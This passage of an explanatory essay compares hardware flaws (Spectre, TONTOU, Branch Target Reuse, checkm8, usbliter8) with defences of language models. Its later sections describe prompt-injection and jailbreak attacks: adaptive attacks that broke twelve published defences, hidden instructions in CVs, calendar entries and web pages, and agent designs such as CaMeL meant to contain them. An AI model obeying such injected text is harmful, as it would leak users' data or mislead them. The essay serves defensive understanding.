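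*Training Solo*, a paper from VUSec, the systems security group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, reports that even perfect separation is insufficient. In this attack, one jump in the kernel misleads the predictor about another, so no prediction has to cross between privilege levels. Intel responded with microcode updates for some of the flaws and a new instruction that stops earlier history from influencing later predictions.

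Some of the failures were ordinary mistakes. *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* (Wikner, 2024) describes an attack on Intel's Golden Cove and Raptor Cove cores that worked because a microcode bug kept certain return predictions after the barrier that should have erased them. VMScape, however, revealed a gap in the protection itself. Existing hardware mitigations covered only the most obvious way for a virtual machine to control predictions on its host, according to the abstract reprinted in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)*.

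A processor can also guess wrong while running its microcode. *Analyzing and Exploiting Branch Mispredictions in Microcode* (2025) found leaks caused by such guesses in Intel's Goldmont processors, including a leak from an internal buffer that no program can normally read. The paper proposes a microcode change that sets sensitive values to zero after a wrong guess, which would mitigate most of the vulnerabilities it describes.

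*SpecIBT* (2026) attributes many of the failures to implementation mistakes, poor compromises between security and speed, and unclear or overly optimistic assumptions. Trujillo, Kotra and colleagues, two of whom work at AMD, argue more broadly that defences against variant 2 are often too specific to one attack and one processor design to generalise.

### TONTOU: an attack after the cleaning

TONTOU stands for "time of neutralization to time of use". Trujillo and Yan use "neutralization" for any measure that removes or isolates what an attacker has put into the predictor. Some time always passes between neutralization and the processor's next prediction. On Intel chips, this gap can be long because neutralization happens when the kernel starts running. Safe RET leaves a gap of only two instructions (six bytes).

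Trujillo and Yan attack during the gap with an interrupt, a signal that makes the processor stop its current work, run a piece of the kernel called the interrupt handler, and then continue where it left off. Linux lets any program set timers that cause interrupts, with a resolution of one nanosecond. Defenders had regarded interrupts as harmless because the handler is part of the kernel. On an AMD Zen 2 processor, the attack works like this:

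1. The attacker prepares the predictor so that the processor will expect imaginary calls while it runs the interrupt handler, as in Inception.
2. The attacker sets a timer and makes a system call.
3. Before one of the kernel's returns, Safe RET makes its harmless call.
4. The timer goes off before the return. The handler runs, and the imaginary calls put a gadget's address into the record that Safe RET has just cleaned.
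5. The kernel carries on with the return. The processor guesses the gadget's address and speculatively runs the gadget, which leaves a trace of a secret in the cache.

An attacker can't set a timer to interrupt at an exact instruction, so the program tries repeatedly. It also uses a second thread on the same core to push Safe RET's instructions out of the cache, which lengthens the gap because the processor has to wait for them. With the system call that Trujillo and Yan chose, about 2 per cent of attempts produced an interrupt in the gap while the attacker controlled the register values the gadget needed.

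The table covers four processors, tested with their default mitigations on. The third column gives the highest share of interrupts that landed within a short system call, and the last column gives the share of attempts in which the processor then ran the gadget on a wrong guess.

| Processor | Defence under attack | Interrupts on target | Successful wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Zen 2 | Safe RET | 97% | 0.75% |
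| AMD Zen 4 | Safe RET | 99% | 0% |
| Intel Cascade Lake Refresh | Software loop that clears the history | 11% | 0.037% |
| Intel Arrow Lake | BHI_DIS_S | 45% | 0.22% |

Even a low rate can matter, since 0.75 per cent of the 100,000 attempts in each run is 750. Zen 4 resisted because Inception did not affect the newest entry in its record of calls, although later research found a way to corrupt the whole record under certain conditions. The Intel tests were easier than a real attack because Trujillo and Yan added their own vulnerable code to the kernel and lengthened the gap with an instruction that wrote 8,192 bytes.

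They built a complete attack only for Zen 2. It ran on a Ryzen 7 4700G with 16 GB of memory and an up-to-date Linux kernel, and used all eight cores. Linux places its kernel at a random location in memory, so the attack first had to find it. It succeeded in all 10 attempts, taking a median of about nine minutes. The attack then read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second with 92 per cent accuracy. At that speed, reading all 16 GB would take about a century, so a real attacker would need to know where to look. In 10 further attempts, which took 18 minutes on average, the attack searched for the file that holds the administrator's scrambled password and found it five times.

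### How the chipmakers responded

AMD decided to mitigate the attack through the Linux kernel. Clubic, a French technology site, reported that AMD's bulletin of 6 August 2026 covers Zen 1 to Zen 4 and attributes the problem to how Linux implements Safe RET. A fix from an AMD engineer went into the maintained versions of Linux the same day.

Intel paid Trujillo and Yan a bonus but added no mitigations. Intel's security announcement, *TONTOU* (2026), relates the attack to older ones that Intel's guidance already addresses, and says the company has not observed a complete real-world attack on Intel processors. Trujillo and Yan object that Intel's guidance does not mention interrupts and that Linux's default mitigations do not prevent the attack.

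Intel has a reasonable case for treating the attack as less urgent on its chips, where an attacker can only send the processor to places that the kernel already jumps to. One of those places must contain a usable gadget, and the attacker must control the right registers when the jump occurs. But earlier researchers found both in Linux, so Intel's position depends on nobody combining them. Arm's position is similar. It told Trujillo and Yan that the attack is a form of "passive leakage", which it does not actively protect against. It later said in a statement published by The Hacker News (2026) that its existing guidance addresses the risk.

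The obvious repair is to clean the predictor again when the interrupt ends. This should work for Safe RET, where the kernel could also go back and repeat the cleaning step. On older Intel chips, it could make the attack more reliable, because the attack there needs the same history on two occasions, whatever that history is, and clearing it after every interrupt would help make the two match. Newer Intel chips have the instruction introduced after Training Solo, which should prevent the problem if the kernel uses it at the end of each interrupt.

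Cleaning again after an interrupt is an instance fix, because an interrupt is only one way to exploit the underlying gap. Trujillo and Yan point out that Inception and some of the Training Solo attacks already exploited a gap of this kind. A class fix would have to guarantee that nothing an attacker does after the cleaning can affect the next guess.

### Branch Target Reuse: predictions that outlive their code

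Branch Target Reuse, which VUSec published in September 2026, concerns machine code that software generates while running. Web browsers use a just-in-time compiler to turn frequently used JavaScript into machine code, and Linux does the same with small filter programs that users can supply. The system deletes this code when it is no longer needed and later puts new code in the same memory.

A processor makes sure that it ultimately executes the new code, but it may keep the predictions it learned from the old. VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (2026) describes an attack in four steps:

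1. The attacker gets the compiler to produce a piece of code and runs it, so the processor learns the address where it starts.
2. The attacker has the system delete the code and put a second piece in overlapping memory. The old starting address now falls somewhere in the middle of the new code.
3. The attacker triggers the jump again. The processor guesses the old address and speculatively starts running the new code from the middle.
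4. The processor discovers the mistake and discards the work, but a trace of the secret stays in the cache.

Starting in the middle is useful to an attacker because what machine code does depends on where the processor starts reading it. The bytes that store the number 1,000 in a program, for example, can also form part of an instruction. An attacker can choose numbers whose bytes form a gadget, and the compiler will accept the program because the gadget never runs when execution starts in the right place.

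VUSec used this to attack Linux on recent Intel chips despite all the enabled mitigations. The attack read 8 bytes per second, which was enough to find the administrator's hashed password by following the kernel's list of running processes to the right page of memory. Linux has an optional setting that disguises the numbers in such programs, but a second version of the attack hid its instructions in jump distances instead.

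TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns hitting JIT engines via side channel attacks* reported much higher speeds, more than 5 kilobytes per second on two Intel core designs. VUSec's own figure is more credible, particularly because TechRadar also quotes a description of the leak as slow.

The results in other software were less complete. In Firefox on Intel chips, predictions survived after code was replaced. VUSec estimated a leak of tens of bytes per second, but a working attack would need further development. GraalVM, Oracle's system for running programs in several languages, has a sandbox that adjusts every memory address so that a program cannot reach outside it. VUSec could make the processor skip the adjustment, but GraalVM's other activity erased the necessary predictions before the attack could use them. According to Phoronix's *Branch Target Reuse, BTR*, every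 processor VUSec evaluated was affected, including chips from Intel, AMD and Arm.

The hardware companies replied that their chips already have suitable controls and that software should use them, so each software developer chose a response:

- Linux clears the predictor on all cores before a new filter program reuses memory that held an earlier one. MITRE's *CVE-2026-64508* (2026), the public record of the flaw, describes the same approach.
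- Oracle places GraalVM's code at random locations, which makes it harder to get new code into the right position.
- Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered clearing the predictor but gave priority to site isolation, which puts different websites in separate processes.

The Linux change comes closest to fixing the whole class, because it prevents any prediction from passing from one filter program to its successor, but it does so only in this part of Linux. Oracle's change leaves the old predictions in place and lowers an attacker's chances of using them. Site isolation doesn't remove the predictions either, but a malicious page would have much less to steal, whichever Spectre variant it used.

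Trujillo, Kotra and colleagues propose a more general defence along the same lines. They observe that every variant 2 attack needs a way to reach the secret after misleading the processor. Their two software techniques, Register Hiding and ShadowCFI, are meant to remove that ability, so a defender doesn't need to predict how the next attack will mislead the processor.

### Contracts between hardware and software

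Another way to protect against undiscovered attacks is to state exactly what a processor may leak. Ordinary manuals specify the results of each instruction but contain little about the traces it leaves in the cache. In *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation*, Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2021) proposed specifying the permitted leaks in a contract that divides responsibility for security between chipmakers and programmers.

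Let C(p, s) be everything the contract allows to leak when program p runs with secret s. Let H(p, s) be everything an attacker can observe on the real chip. The two sides have separate obligations:

- The chip must not reveal more than the contract allows. For every program and every pair of secrets s and t, if C(p, s) = C(p, t), then H(p, s) = H(p, t).
- The program must not put its secret into what the contract allows to leak. For every pair of secrets, C(p, s) = C(p, t).

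If both sides meet their obligations, H(p, s) = H(p, t), so the attacker observes the same thing whatever the secret is. The proof does not depend on any particular attack, so it also covers future ones, as long as the attacker can observe only what H includes.

The earlier example of variant 1 shows how the choice of contract matters. A program checks that x is below 4 before it uses a value from a list, and the attacker asks for position 9, which holds a secret digit. Suppose a strict contract allows a processor to leak only the addresses that a program reads on the correct path. On that path, the program rejects position 9 and never reads the secret, so it complies with the contract. The processor breaks the contract if it loads entry 7 of the probe list when the secret is 7 and entry 3 when the secret is 3.

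A looser contract might also allow leaks of addresses that the processor reads after a wrong guess. The same processor would then satisfy the contract, but the program would violate it, so the programmer would have to add a barrier or similar protection. Either contract makes it clear who has to fix the problem, which was unclear when Intel and the MIT researchers disagreed about TONTOU.

Guarnieri and colleagues used a simplified model of a processor to prove which contracts several proposed hardware defences satisfy. They also showed how existing verification tools can check programs against a contract. In 2023, Wang, Mohr and colleagues verified contracts for the real designs of three open-source processors, which were small compared with the processors in PCs and servers.

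Few chips on sale come with a contract that covers speculation. Intel and Arm publish lists of instructions whose running time does not depend on the data they process, but these lists don't cover what a processor may do after a wrong guess. A strict contract on speculation would rule out some of the guessing that makes a processor fast, and even a loose one would restrict the shortcuts designers could use in later models. The chipmaker would also have to verify that a large, secret design with many interacting parts meets the contract.

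Researchers can test a finished chip from the outside. *Revizor* (Oleksenko, Fetzer and colleagues, 2022) runs randomly generated programs and checks whether the processor leaks more than a given contract allows. It found violations in Intel processors, including known forms of Spectre, but such tests cannot prove that a chip has no others.

Without a contract, the meaning of a security setting can change between processor generations, so a program's developers cannot prove much about its safety. Earlier research had found that the BHI_DIS_S control completely stops the kernel from using history to predict jumps. Trujillo and Yan found that this was true of Intel's Raptor Lake, where their attack never worked, but the attack succeeded on the newer Arrow Lake with the same control switched on. They suspect that Intel implemented the control differently in the newer chip.

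### Twelve defences for language models

Training a model to refuse a known jailbreak is an instance fix. Developers usually hope that the model will also learn to refuse similar jailbreaks, and a good result on a standard set of attacks can suggest that it has. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, used new attacks to retest 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences had attack success rates close to zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

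The difference came from how the researchers chose their attacks. Developers often test a defence with a fixed list of attacks, or with weak automated ones that aren't tailored to it. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker studies the defence and keeps adjusting the input until the attack succeeds. They used several kinds of automated search as well as human testers.

A pupil who wants a homework tutor to write an essay is unlikely to go to so much trouble, so a defence that fails this test can still prevent much casual misuse. But the original figures did not show that any of these defences stopped the whole class of attacks. The paid attackers who tested Anthropic's classifiers could also adapt to the defence, so their low number of successes is better evidence than a score on a fixed list of attacks.

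The hardware attackers had to find a specific false assumption, such as that interrupts are harmless. Nasr and colleagues could rely much more on general search, because most defences for models don't guarantee any property. These defences make the model less likely to give a bad answer to inputs its developers have tried, so a search can look for other inputs that still work.

### Could a model have a contract?

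A contract for a model would need a property that someone can state exactly and prove for every input. "The model never helps with a forbidden task" is not exact enough, because two careful people can disagree about whether an answer helps.

A more promising idea is to copy the form of the hardware contract and require that certain changes to the input not affect the output. In the recruitment example, the model would have to give a CV the same score with and without a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. But other changes to the CV, such as an extra qualification, should affect the score. The contract would therefore have to define which words are instructions and which are information about the candidate, and language models have no boundary between the two.

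Exact guarantees are possible for narrower properties. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) covers attacks that add meaningless tokens to the end of a forbidden request to get it past a filter. The method removes the last token and runs the filter on what remains, then removes the last two, and so on up to a chosen limit. If the filter flags any version, the system blocks the request. If the limit is 20 and an attacker adds 15 tokens, one of the versions is the original request, so the system blocks the attack whenever the filter would have flagged that request on its own.

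By the test at the start of this section, this is a class fix, since it covers every possible string up to the limit. But the class is small because it excludes rephrased requests, which contain no added string for the method to remove. The guarantee is also only as reliable as the filter's judgment of plain requests. The extra checks take time and give the filter more chances to block harmless requests.

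Under the looser hardware contract, the processor may leak what it reads after a wrong guess, and programmers must keep secrets safe anyway. Developers could likewise assume that a model may follow any instruction in any text it reads, and prove limits on what the software around it can do. For the recruitment system, they might prove that no CV can cause the software to send an interview invitation without a recruiter's approval. That guarantee would hold against every new form of prompt injection, provided that the software has no mistakes. It would not cover the score, so a candidate with hidden text in a CV could still appear at the top of the recruiter's list.

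## Moving the security boundary away from the flawed part

A guarantee about the software around a model is useful because it holds even if the model misbehaves. Google's Chrome developers took a similar approach to Spectre in 2018. They spent several months trying to stop attacks inside the browser, concluded that they could not, and moved sensitive data out of the attacker's reach.

Most web pages contain JavaScript, so a browser runs code written by strangers. Before 2018, Chrome could run pages from several websites in one process, a running program with its own address space. It relied on JavaScript's rules to stop one site's code from reading another's data. Software enforces those rules with checks, and Spectre variant 1 bypasses that kind of check.

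### Coarser clocks

The developers of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, could have stopped Spectre either by keeping secrets from leaving a trace in the cache or by preventing an attacker from timing memory reads to find the trace.

Changing the clock was easier. The most precise clock available to a web page had a resolution of 5 microseconds. Chrome coarsened it to 100 microseconds and added random variation. Browser makers also agreed to disable SharedArrayBuffer, a memory-sharing feature, because attackers could use it to build a clock from a counting thread, as Kocher and colleagues did in their attack.

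An attacker can make a small timing difference visible on a coarse clock by repeating the operation that causes it. Mcilroy and colleagues give the example of a processor that runs at 3 billion cycles per second. Reading a value takes 3 cycles from the nearest cache and 12 from the next, a difference of 3 nanoseconds. About 33,000 repetitions turn that into 100 microseconds. In general, if each repetition adds a difference of d and the clock can be wrong by up to B, the attacker needs roughly B/d repetitions.

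V8's developers wrote attack code that used many cache lines at once and produced timing differences of up to 600 microseconds. In 2021, two Google security engineers, Röttger and Janc, reported an attack that read 60 bytes per second with clocks no more precise than a millisecond. Coarser clocks slow an attacker down, but they inconvenience developers whose programs need precise timing.

### Barriers and masks

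V8 translates JavaScript into machine code, so its developers could add protection to that code. They tried barriers that stop speculation, together with retpolines for indirect jumps. This made the Octane benchmark run two to three times slower.

They then let the processor guess but made the guesses useless to an attacker. In the earlier example of variant 1, a list has four entries, and an attacker asks for position 9, which holds the secret digit 7. With V8's technique, the code would look roughly like this:

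```
1  poison = 1
2  inside = (x < size)
3  if (inside)
4      poison = poison * inside
5      value = list[x] * poison
6      y = probe[value]
```

- Line 1 sets `poison` to 1, its value as long as the processor is on the correct path.
- Line 2 compares the position with the size of the list and stores 1 for true or 0 for false.
- Line 3 is the ordinary bounds check. The processor may guess "true" before it knows the size.
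- Line 4 multiplies `poison` by the result of the comparison. The processor has to wait for that result, because it predicts which path to take but not the outcome of a multiplication. For position 9, `poison` becomes 0.
- Line 5 reads the secret 7 and multiplies it by 0.
- Line 6 therefore reads entry 0 of `probe`, whatever the secret was.

For a valid position, `poison` stays at 1 and the program works as before. V8 kept `poison` in a dedicated register and applied it to every memory read in the code it generated. The compiler had to add these steps very late, because its optimisations might otherwise have removed multiplications that never change a correct result.

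Mcilroy and colleagues measured several defences separately on Octane:

| Defence | Aimed at | Effect on Octane |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier at every branch | Variant 1 | 2.8 times slower |
| Retpoline at every generated indirect jump | Variant 2 | 1.52 times slower |
| Masking of list positions only | Variant 1 attacks on lists | 10% slower |
| `poison` applied to all reads | Variant 1, including attacks on type checks | 19% slower |

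They also sketched a proof that masking stops variant 1 on a simplified processor. Their version multiplies the address, rather than the value, by `poison`, so after a wrong guess the processor reads only address 0, which they assume holds no secret. The proof does not cover variant 2, in which an attacker can send the processor to code without masking.

### The universal read gadget

While some of V8's developers worked on defences, others looked for new attacks and made faster progress. Mcilroy and colleagues concluded that untrusted code, even if it obeys all the rules of its programming language, can usually build a "universal read gadget", a routine that returns the data stored at any address in its process.

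One attack makes the processor use a number as an address. Suppose a program handles photos and counters. A photo object contains the address of its image data, and a counter object has an ordinary number in the same place. The attacker runs the program on photos until the processor predicts that the next object will also be a photo, then supplies a counter whose number is the address of a secret. The processor acts on the wrong prediction and reads the secret at that address, which leaves a trace in the cache.

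The claim assumes that the attacker has a clock of any resolution and a processor with a suitable form of speculation, which most processors had. Building the gadget also takes detailed knowledge of the processor and of how the language works internally. The gadget may need a long training phase and many attempts, because other activity disturbs the cache. It can read memory only within its own process, and it can't modify that memory.

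Mcilroy and colleagues applied this conclusion to most programming languages that provide a clock. Their demonstrations were in C++, JavaScript and WebAssembly, another language that browsers run. In JavaScript with a low-resolution clock, they read more than 10 bytes per second, which is slow but fast enough to read something as short as a password.

### Why the developers stopped

V8's developers gave four reasons for abandoning software mitigations:

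1. The work took more effort than the threat justified. Ordinary bugs in V8 could let an attacker read memory faster or even take control of the process.
2. The mitigations slowed programs down and made V8 more complicated, which could introduce new weaknesses.
3. It was hard to test whether a mitigation still worked. At least once, a later optimisation removed important protections without the engineer noticing.
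4. They found no practical software defence against some attacks, particularly variant 4.

More staff might have helped with testing and complexity, but probably not with variant 4, the Speculative Store Bypass attack described earlier. To defend against it, a compiler has to assume that any value it has just saved, including its own temporary values, may be missing when the program next reads it. Mcilroy and colleagues estimated that protecting the temporary values alone might take years of work, with no assurance of catching every case. They would also have had to protect the browser's millions of lines of C++.

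### Site isolation

Chrome's developers instead assumed that a web page can read everything in its process, so they kept most data worth stealing out of that process. Under site isolation, each process that displays web pages handles pages from only one site.

Suppose a malicious page embeds a webmail page in a frame. Chrome used to run both in the same process, so the malicious page could use Spectre to read the user's messages. With site isolation, the webmail page runs in a separate process with its own address space. The malicious page can still use Spectre, but it can read only its own site's data.

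A page could also try to bring the data into its own process by requesting a private file from the webmail site as if it were an image. The browser would fail to display the file, but its contents would already be in the page's memory. Chrome therefore added cross-origin read blocking, which checks responses from other sites and withholds web pages and files in formats commonly used for private data.

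*Mitigating Spectre with Site Isolation in Chrome* (Reis, 2018) announced in July 2018 that site isolation was on for 99 per cent of desktop users. Google could do this quickly because it had been working on site isolation for years, originally to limit the damage from ordinary browser bugs. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) puts the size of the change at almost 450,000 lines of code.

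In measurements among Chrome's users, site isolation raised the typical number of page processes from 4.4 to 6.2, total memory use by 9 to 13 per cent, and the time before a page first showed content by at most 2.25 per cent. The isolation let Chrome remove the Spectre mitigations from its JavaScript compiler and restore the precise clocks wherever site isolation was on. Browsers later restricted SharedArrayBuffer again, and by 2021 a page had to accept extra isolation to use it.

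Spectre itself still worked. Röttger and Janc's demonstration in 2021 read 1,000 bytes per second from Chrome's memory on an Intel Skylake processor.

### What site isolation left exposed

Chrome defines a site as every address under one registered domain, so a company's payroll page can share a process with an abandoned page elsewhere on the company's domain. A narrower definition would have caused problems for websites that combine pages from different addresses under one domain, which accounted for up to 13.4 per cent of page loads. Images, videos and scripts from other sites can still enter a page's process, because the web allows pages to embed them. Phones did not have site isolation at first because they have less memory to spare.

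In *Spook.js*, Agarwal, O'Connell and colleagues attacked Chrome through these gaps. The Hacker News' *New Spook.js Attack Bypasses Google* (2021) gives the example of a page on one part of a domain reading data from a page on another part. The mistake was in where Chrome's developers had drawn the boundary. Daniel Genkin, a co-author of *Spook.js*, told The Record (*New CPU side-channel attack takes aim at Chrome's Site Isolation feature*) that properly isolated sites remained out of reach. Chrome's developers responded to the research by stopping browser extensions from sharing processes with each other and by isolating more sites where users log in.

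Site isolation also depends on the layers below the browser. Chromium's *Post-Spectre Threat Model Re-Think*, from the open-source project behind Chrome, leaves the job of keeping processes apart to the hardware, microcode and operating system. If they fail, a browser can do nothing. Meltdown was such a failure, and site isolation would not have contained it without page-table isolation.

### Lowering a model's privileges

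David C's advice on prompt injection is equally pessimistic. He tells developers to assume that, in the worst case, an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. He therefore prefers deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that applies fixed rules.

His rule that a model should have no more privileges than whoever wrote the text it is reading comes from a discussion on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. He also advises developers to log failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts and the early ones may be visible.

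The privilege rule prevents a lot of useful work. Suppose Alice asks her agent to answer a customer's email using information from her files. The customer has no right to open the files, so the agent can't open them either once it has read the email.

### CaMeL and a calendar email

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and the university ETH Zurich published in 2025, is less restrictive because it separates planning from reading. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, call the general approach "code-then-execute". Their example is a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. A model that sees only this request writes a short program:

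```
events = read_calendar(today)
text = reader("Turn this into a schedule", events)
send_email(to = johns_address, body = text)
```

Suppose an outsider has added a meeting to the calendar with a hidden instruction to send the user's private messages to another address.

1. The planning model writes the program before anything opens the calendar, so the hidden instruction cannot affect which steps it contains.
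2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line and stores the calendar entries under the name `events`. The planning model never sees them.
3. The interpreter passes the entries to `reader`, a second model that has no tools. This model may obey the hidden instruction, but all it can do is return text.
4. The interpreter sends that text to John. The program has no step that opens private messages, and John's address was in the request.

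The outsider can still change what John reads. The email might list a meeting that does not exist, or include a link to a malicious website.

A fixed program gives less protection if the recipient's address comes from outside text, as when a user asks the assistant to send a file to an address in an email. CaMeL therefore also has a policy on which data each action may use. According to *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, CaMeL derives this policy only from the user's request and doesn't let outside text change it.

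Planning first also makes some tasks impossible. If Alice asks her agent to carry out a checklist a colleague emailed her, the planning model cannot write the steps because it hasn't read the list.

*AutoDojo* (2026), an independent evaluation that generates new attacks for each defence, found CaMeL the most effective of the defences it tested. However, CaMeL also caused the largest loss of performance on ordinary tasks with four of the five models. Rewording an attack does not help against CaMeL as long as its policies are correct, because they depend on where data came from rather than on its content. *AutoDojo* was generally more successful against defences that rely on a model's judgment while the agent runs.

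*INFUSE* reports a less favourable result for a simplified version of CaMeL, adapted for agents that type commands into a computer. This version checked commands against a fixed policy but left out CaMeL's interpreter and separate reading model. It did not measurably improve security, while a model trained to resist injection did. The result applies only to that adaptation, as *INFUSE* acknowledges, but it is a warning to developers who want CaMeL's security without rebuilding their agents.

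### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend agents that do less. Once an agent has read outside text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action. They describe six designs, some of which overlap:

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results; a user's own request can still affect the choice |
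| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside text | Change the content of those actions |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only something simple, such as yes or no | Get a wrong answer about that document |
| Dual LLM | One model has tools; another reads outside text and has none | Change the text the reading model produces |
| Code-then-execute | The plan is a program, as in CaMeL | Change the text that passes through the program |
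| Context-minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence steps taken before the removal |

The more freedom a pattern gives the agent, the more an attacker can usually do. A furniture shop's action-selector might be able only to fetch the link to a customer's last order or point them to the password page. It is safe from instructions in the shop's data, but it cannot explain what the data means. An agent that plans first can do more, but even a short plan can be dangerous. If the plan lets the agent find and move files, an injected instruction could make it move private files to a public folder.

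Map-reduce is a good compromise for some work. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and send them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can be misclassified as an invoice and sent to the accounts department, but it can't affect how the agent treats any other file.

Asking the user to approve each action is another option, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend it for sensitive ones. But tired users approve things they shouldn't, and even a careful user may miss private data that an attacker has hidden in an email as invisible characters.

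### Browser agents

Browser makers now face both problems in the same product. An agent that uses the web for its owner may read a stranger's product review and a bank statement in the same session. Site isolation keeps the two pages in separate processes, but the agent can bring their contents together in one prompt. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) calls prompt injection through web content the main new threat to such browsers. The University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* describes a demonstration on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas in which one site stole data from another. It also reports conditions that could allow the same theft in several other browsers, including Chrome, if an injection succeeded.

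Google's response extends site isolation to the agent. Google Cloud says it limits the agent to sites relevant to its current task. The browser can enforce part of this limit by never sending data from other sites to the model, according to a Google statement in TechBriefly's *Google uses Gemini critic model to monitor Chrome agents* (2025). Chrome also withholds saved passwords from the model and asks the user before a purchase.

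The design also includes a separate model, partly inspired by CaMeL, that can veto the agent's actions. This model receives only a description of each proposed action, so it is harder for a malicious page to influence. But the veto still depends on a model's judgment, so it doesn't provide the kind of guarantee that withholding the data does.

### What enforces the boundary around a model

Chrome relies on the operating system to give each process its own memory map, and on the processor to check every access against it. An agent's developer can get similarly firm enforcement from ordinary software. If CaMeL's program has no step that opens private messages, text in a calendar entry cannot add one. The developer can also run the agent in a process without access to the messages, so that the hardware helps enforce the limit.

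Deciding what the boundary should allow is harder for an agent than for a browser. Chrome can tell whether two pages belong to the same site by comparing their addresses, but no such comparison shows which files Alice's agent needs to answer a customer. In CaMeL, a model decides this when it writes the program. Outsiders can't influence that model, but it may misunderstand the request, and the developer may make a mistake in the policy.

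Most web pages also don't need another site's secrets, so Chrome could separate sites with little inconvenience to users. But Alice's agent needs both the customer's email and Alice's files to write the reply. Even if a separate model drafts it, that model has to see both, and a hidden instruction could make it include more from the files than the customer should know.

Spectre can read data but doesn't alter what a program does, so an attack that finds no secrets achieves nothing. Prompt injection changes the model's output, and the output is often what the user needs from the model. Suppose a manager asks for a summary of a supplier's contract, and hidden text in the contract tells the model to leave out the penalty clause. The model can produce a misleading summary even if it has no access to tools or private data. It can also leave out the clause by mistake.

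Moving the boundary does little against jailbreaks either. If a model has learned how to make a weapon, that information is in its weights, and the developer cannot put it in a separate process.

Requiring human approval does not fix the misleading summary, because the manager may rely on that summary when deciding whether to sign. Someone would have to check it against the contract, which is the work the manager was using the model to avoid.

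## Limiting a permanent flaw by what the attacker needs: checkm8 and usbliter8

A permanent flaw may still be tolerable if few people can ever use it. Anyone holding an affected iPhone can take over its start-up with checkm8 or usbliter8. But neither exploit works over the internet, and neither decrypts the owner's photos by itself, so most owners can tolerate the flaw.

### Why the first link matters most

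Apple's secure boot chain starts with the boot ROM, which checks Apple's signature on the loader, iBoot, before running it. If Apple releases an update that makes iBoot stricter about what it loads, an attacker who controls the boot ROM can skip the signature check and start an altered iBoot without the new rule. The same goes for any later update, because the boot ROM runs before the updated software.

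The boot ROM also includes a recovery mode for phones that won't start. In this mode, called Device Firmware Upgrade (DFU) mode, the phone waits for a computer to send it software over a USB cable. A person with the phone can force it into DFU mode. Both exploits attack the way the phone handles USB messages in this mode, before it has loaded any software that Apple can update.

### Two faults in handling USB

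Hatleback, Dormann and Manion described the fault behind checkm8 in December 2019 for CERT/CC, a centre that publishes notes on security flaws. They identified it as a "use-after-free", in which a program frees a piece of memory but later uses it. If an attacker has filled that memory in the meantime, the program acts on the attacker's data. On Apple's A5 to A11 chips, this lets the attacker run any code at start-up. The affected phones range from the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X, and some iPads, Apple Watches and Apple TVs have the same chips.

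Paradigm Shift's *Introducing usbliter8* (2026) traces the fault behind usbliter8 to the USB controller, a circuit designed by the chip company Synopsys that writes incoming messages into memory. A standard set-up message is 8 bytes long. The controller stores three in a row, then moves back 24 bytes to where the first one began and reuses the space. But it also accepts shorter messages, and it moves back 24 bytes even if the three messages took up only 12. It then writes the next message 12 bytes before the start of the space, overwriting whatever is stored there. An attacker can repeat this to reach data further back and eventually take control of the processor.

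Paradigm Shift, a Spanish company that develops hacking tools for governments, confirmed that the attack works on the A12 and A13, and on two Apple Watch chips, the S4 and S5. It fails on the older A11 because that chip's USB software returns the controller to the correct position after every message, and on the A14 and later chips because they restrict which parts of memory the controller can write to. Either measure would have protected the A12 and A13, but Apple can't add one now because the code that would have to apply it is in the boot ROM.

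The A13 also attaches a cryptographic check to some of the addresses that the processor uses to find its place in a program. This defence stopped the simple attack that had worked on the A12, but Paradigm Shift found a longer attack that bypasses it.

### What an attacker needs

| | checkm8 | usbliter8 |
|---|---|---|
| Year of publication | 2019 | 2026 |
| Main chips | A5 to A11 | A12 and A13 |
| Possession of the device | Needed | Needed |
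| Cable and DFU mode | Needed | Needed |
| Other equipment | A computer; for the A5, also a microcontroller board | A microcontroller board |
| After a restart | The attacker has to run it again | The attacker has to run it again |
| Secure Enclave | The exploit does not break it | The exploit does not break it |

usbliter8 needs a microcontroller board, a small programmable computer, because an ordinary computer's USB hardware won't send the malformed messages that trigger the fault. This isn't much of an obstacle, because suitable boards are on general sale. According to the project's own description, reproduced in codeKK's *usbliter8*, the exploit runs in 0.7 to 1.2 seconds.

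Reports disagree about whether code installed by usbliter8 survives a restart. MacRumors wrote that it does. The researchers' project description calls the exploit "tethered", meaning that someone has to run it again each time the phone starts, and their write-up supports this. The attack overwrites the boot ROM's working memory but cannot alter the boot ROM itself. At the next ordinary start, the boot ROM runs from the beginning and rejects any loader without Apple's signature. An attacker who leaves an altered system on the phone would need the board and cable again to start it.

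A similar confusion arose over checkm8, which its discoverer, axi0mX, had announced as "permanent". In *New iOS exploit checkm8 allows permanent compromise of iPhones* (2019), the security company Malwarebytes first took this to mean that the exploit modified the boot ROM. It corrected the article the same day, because only the fault is permanent.

### What stays locked

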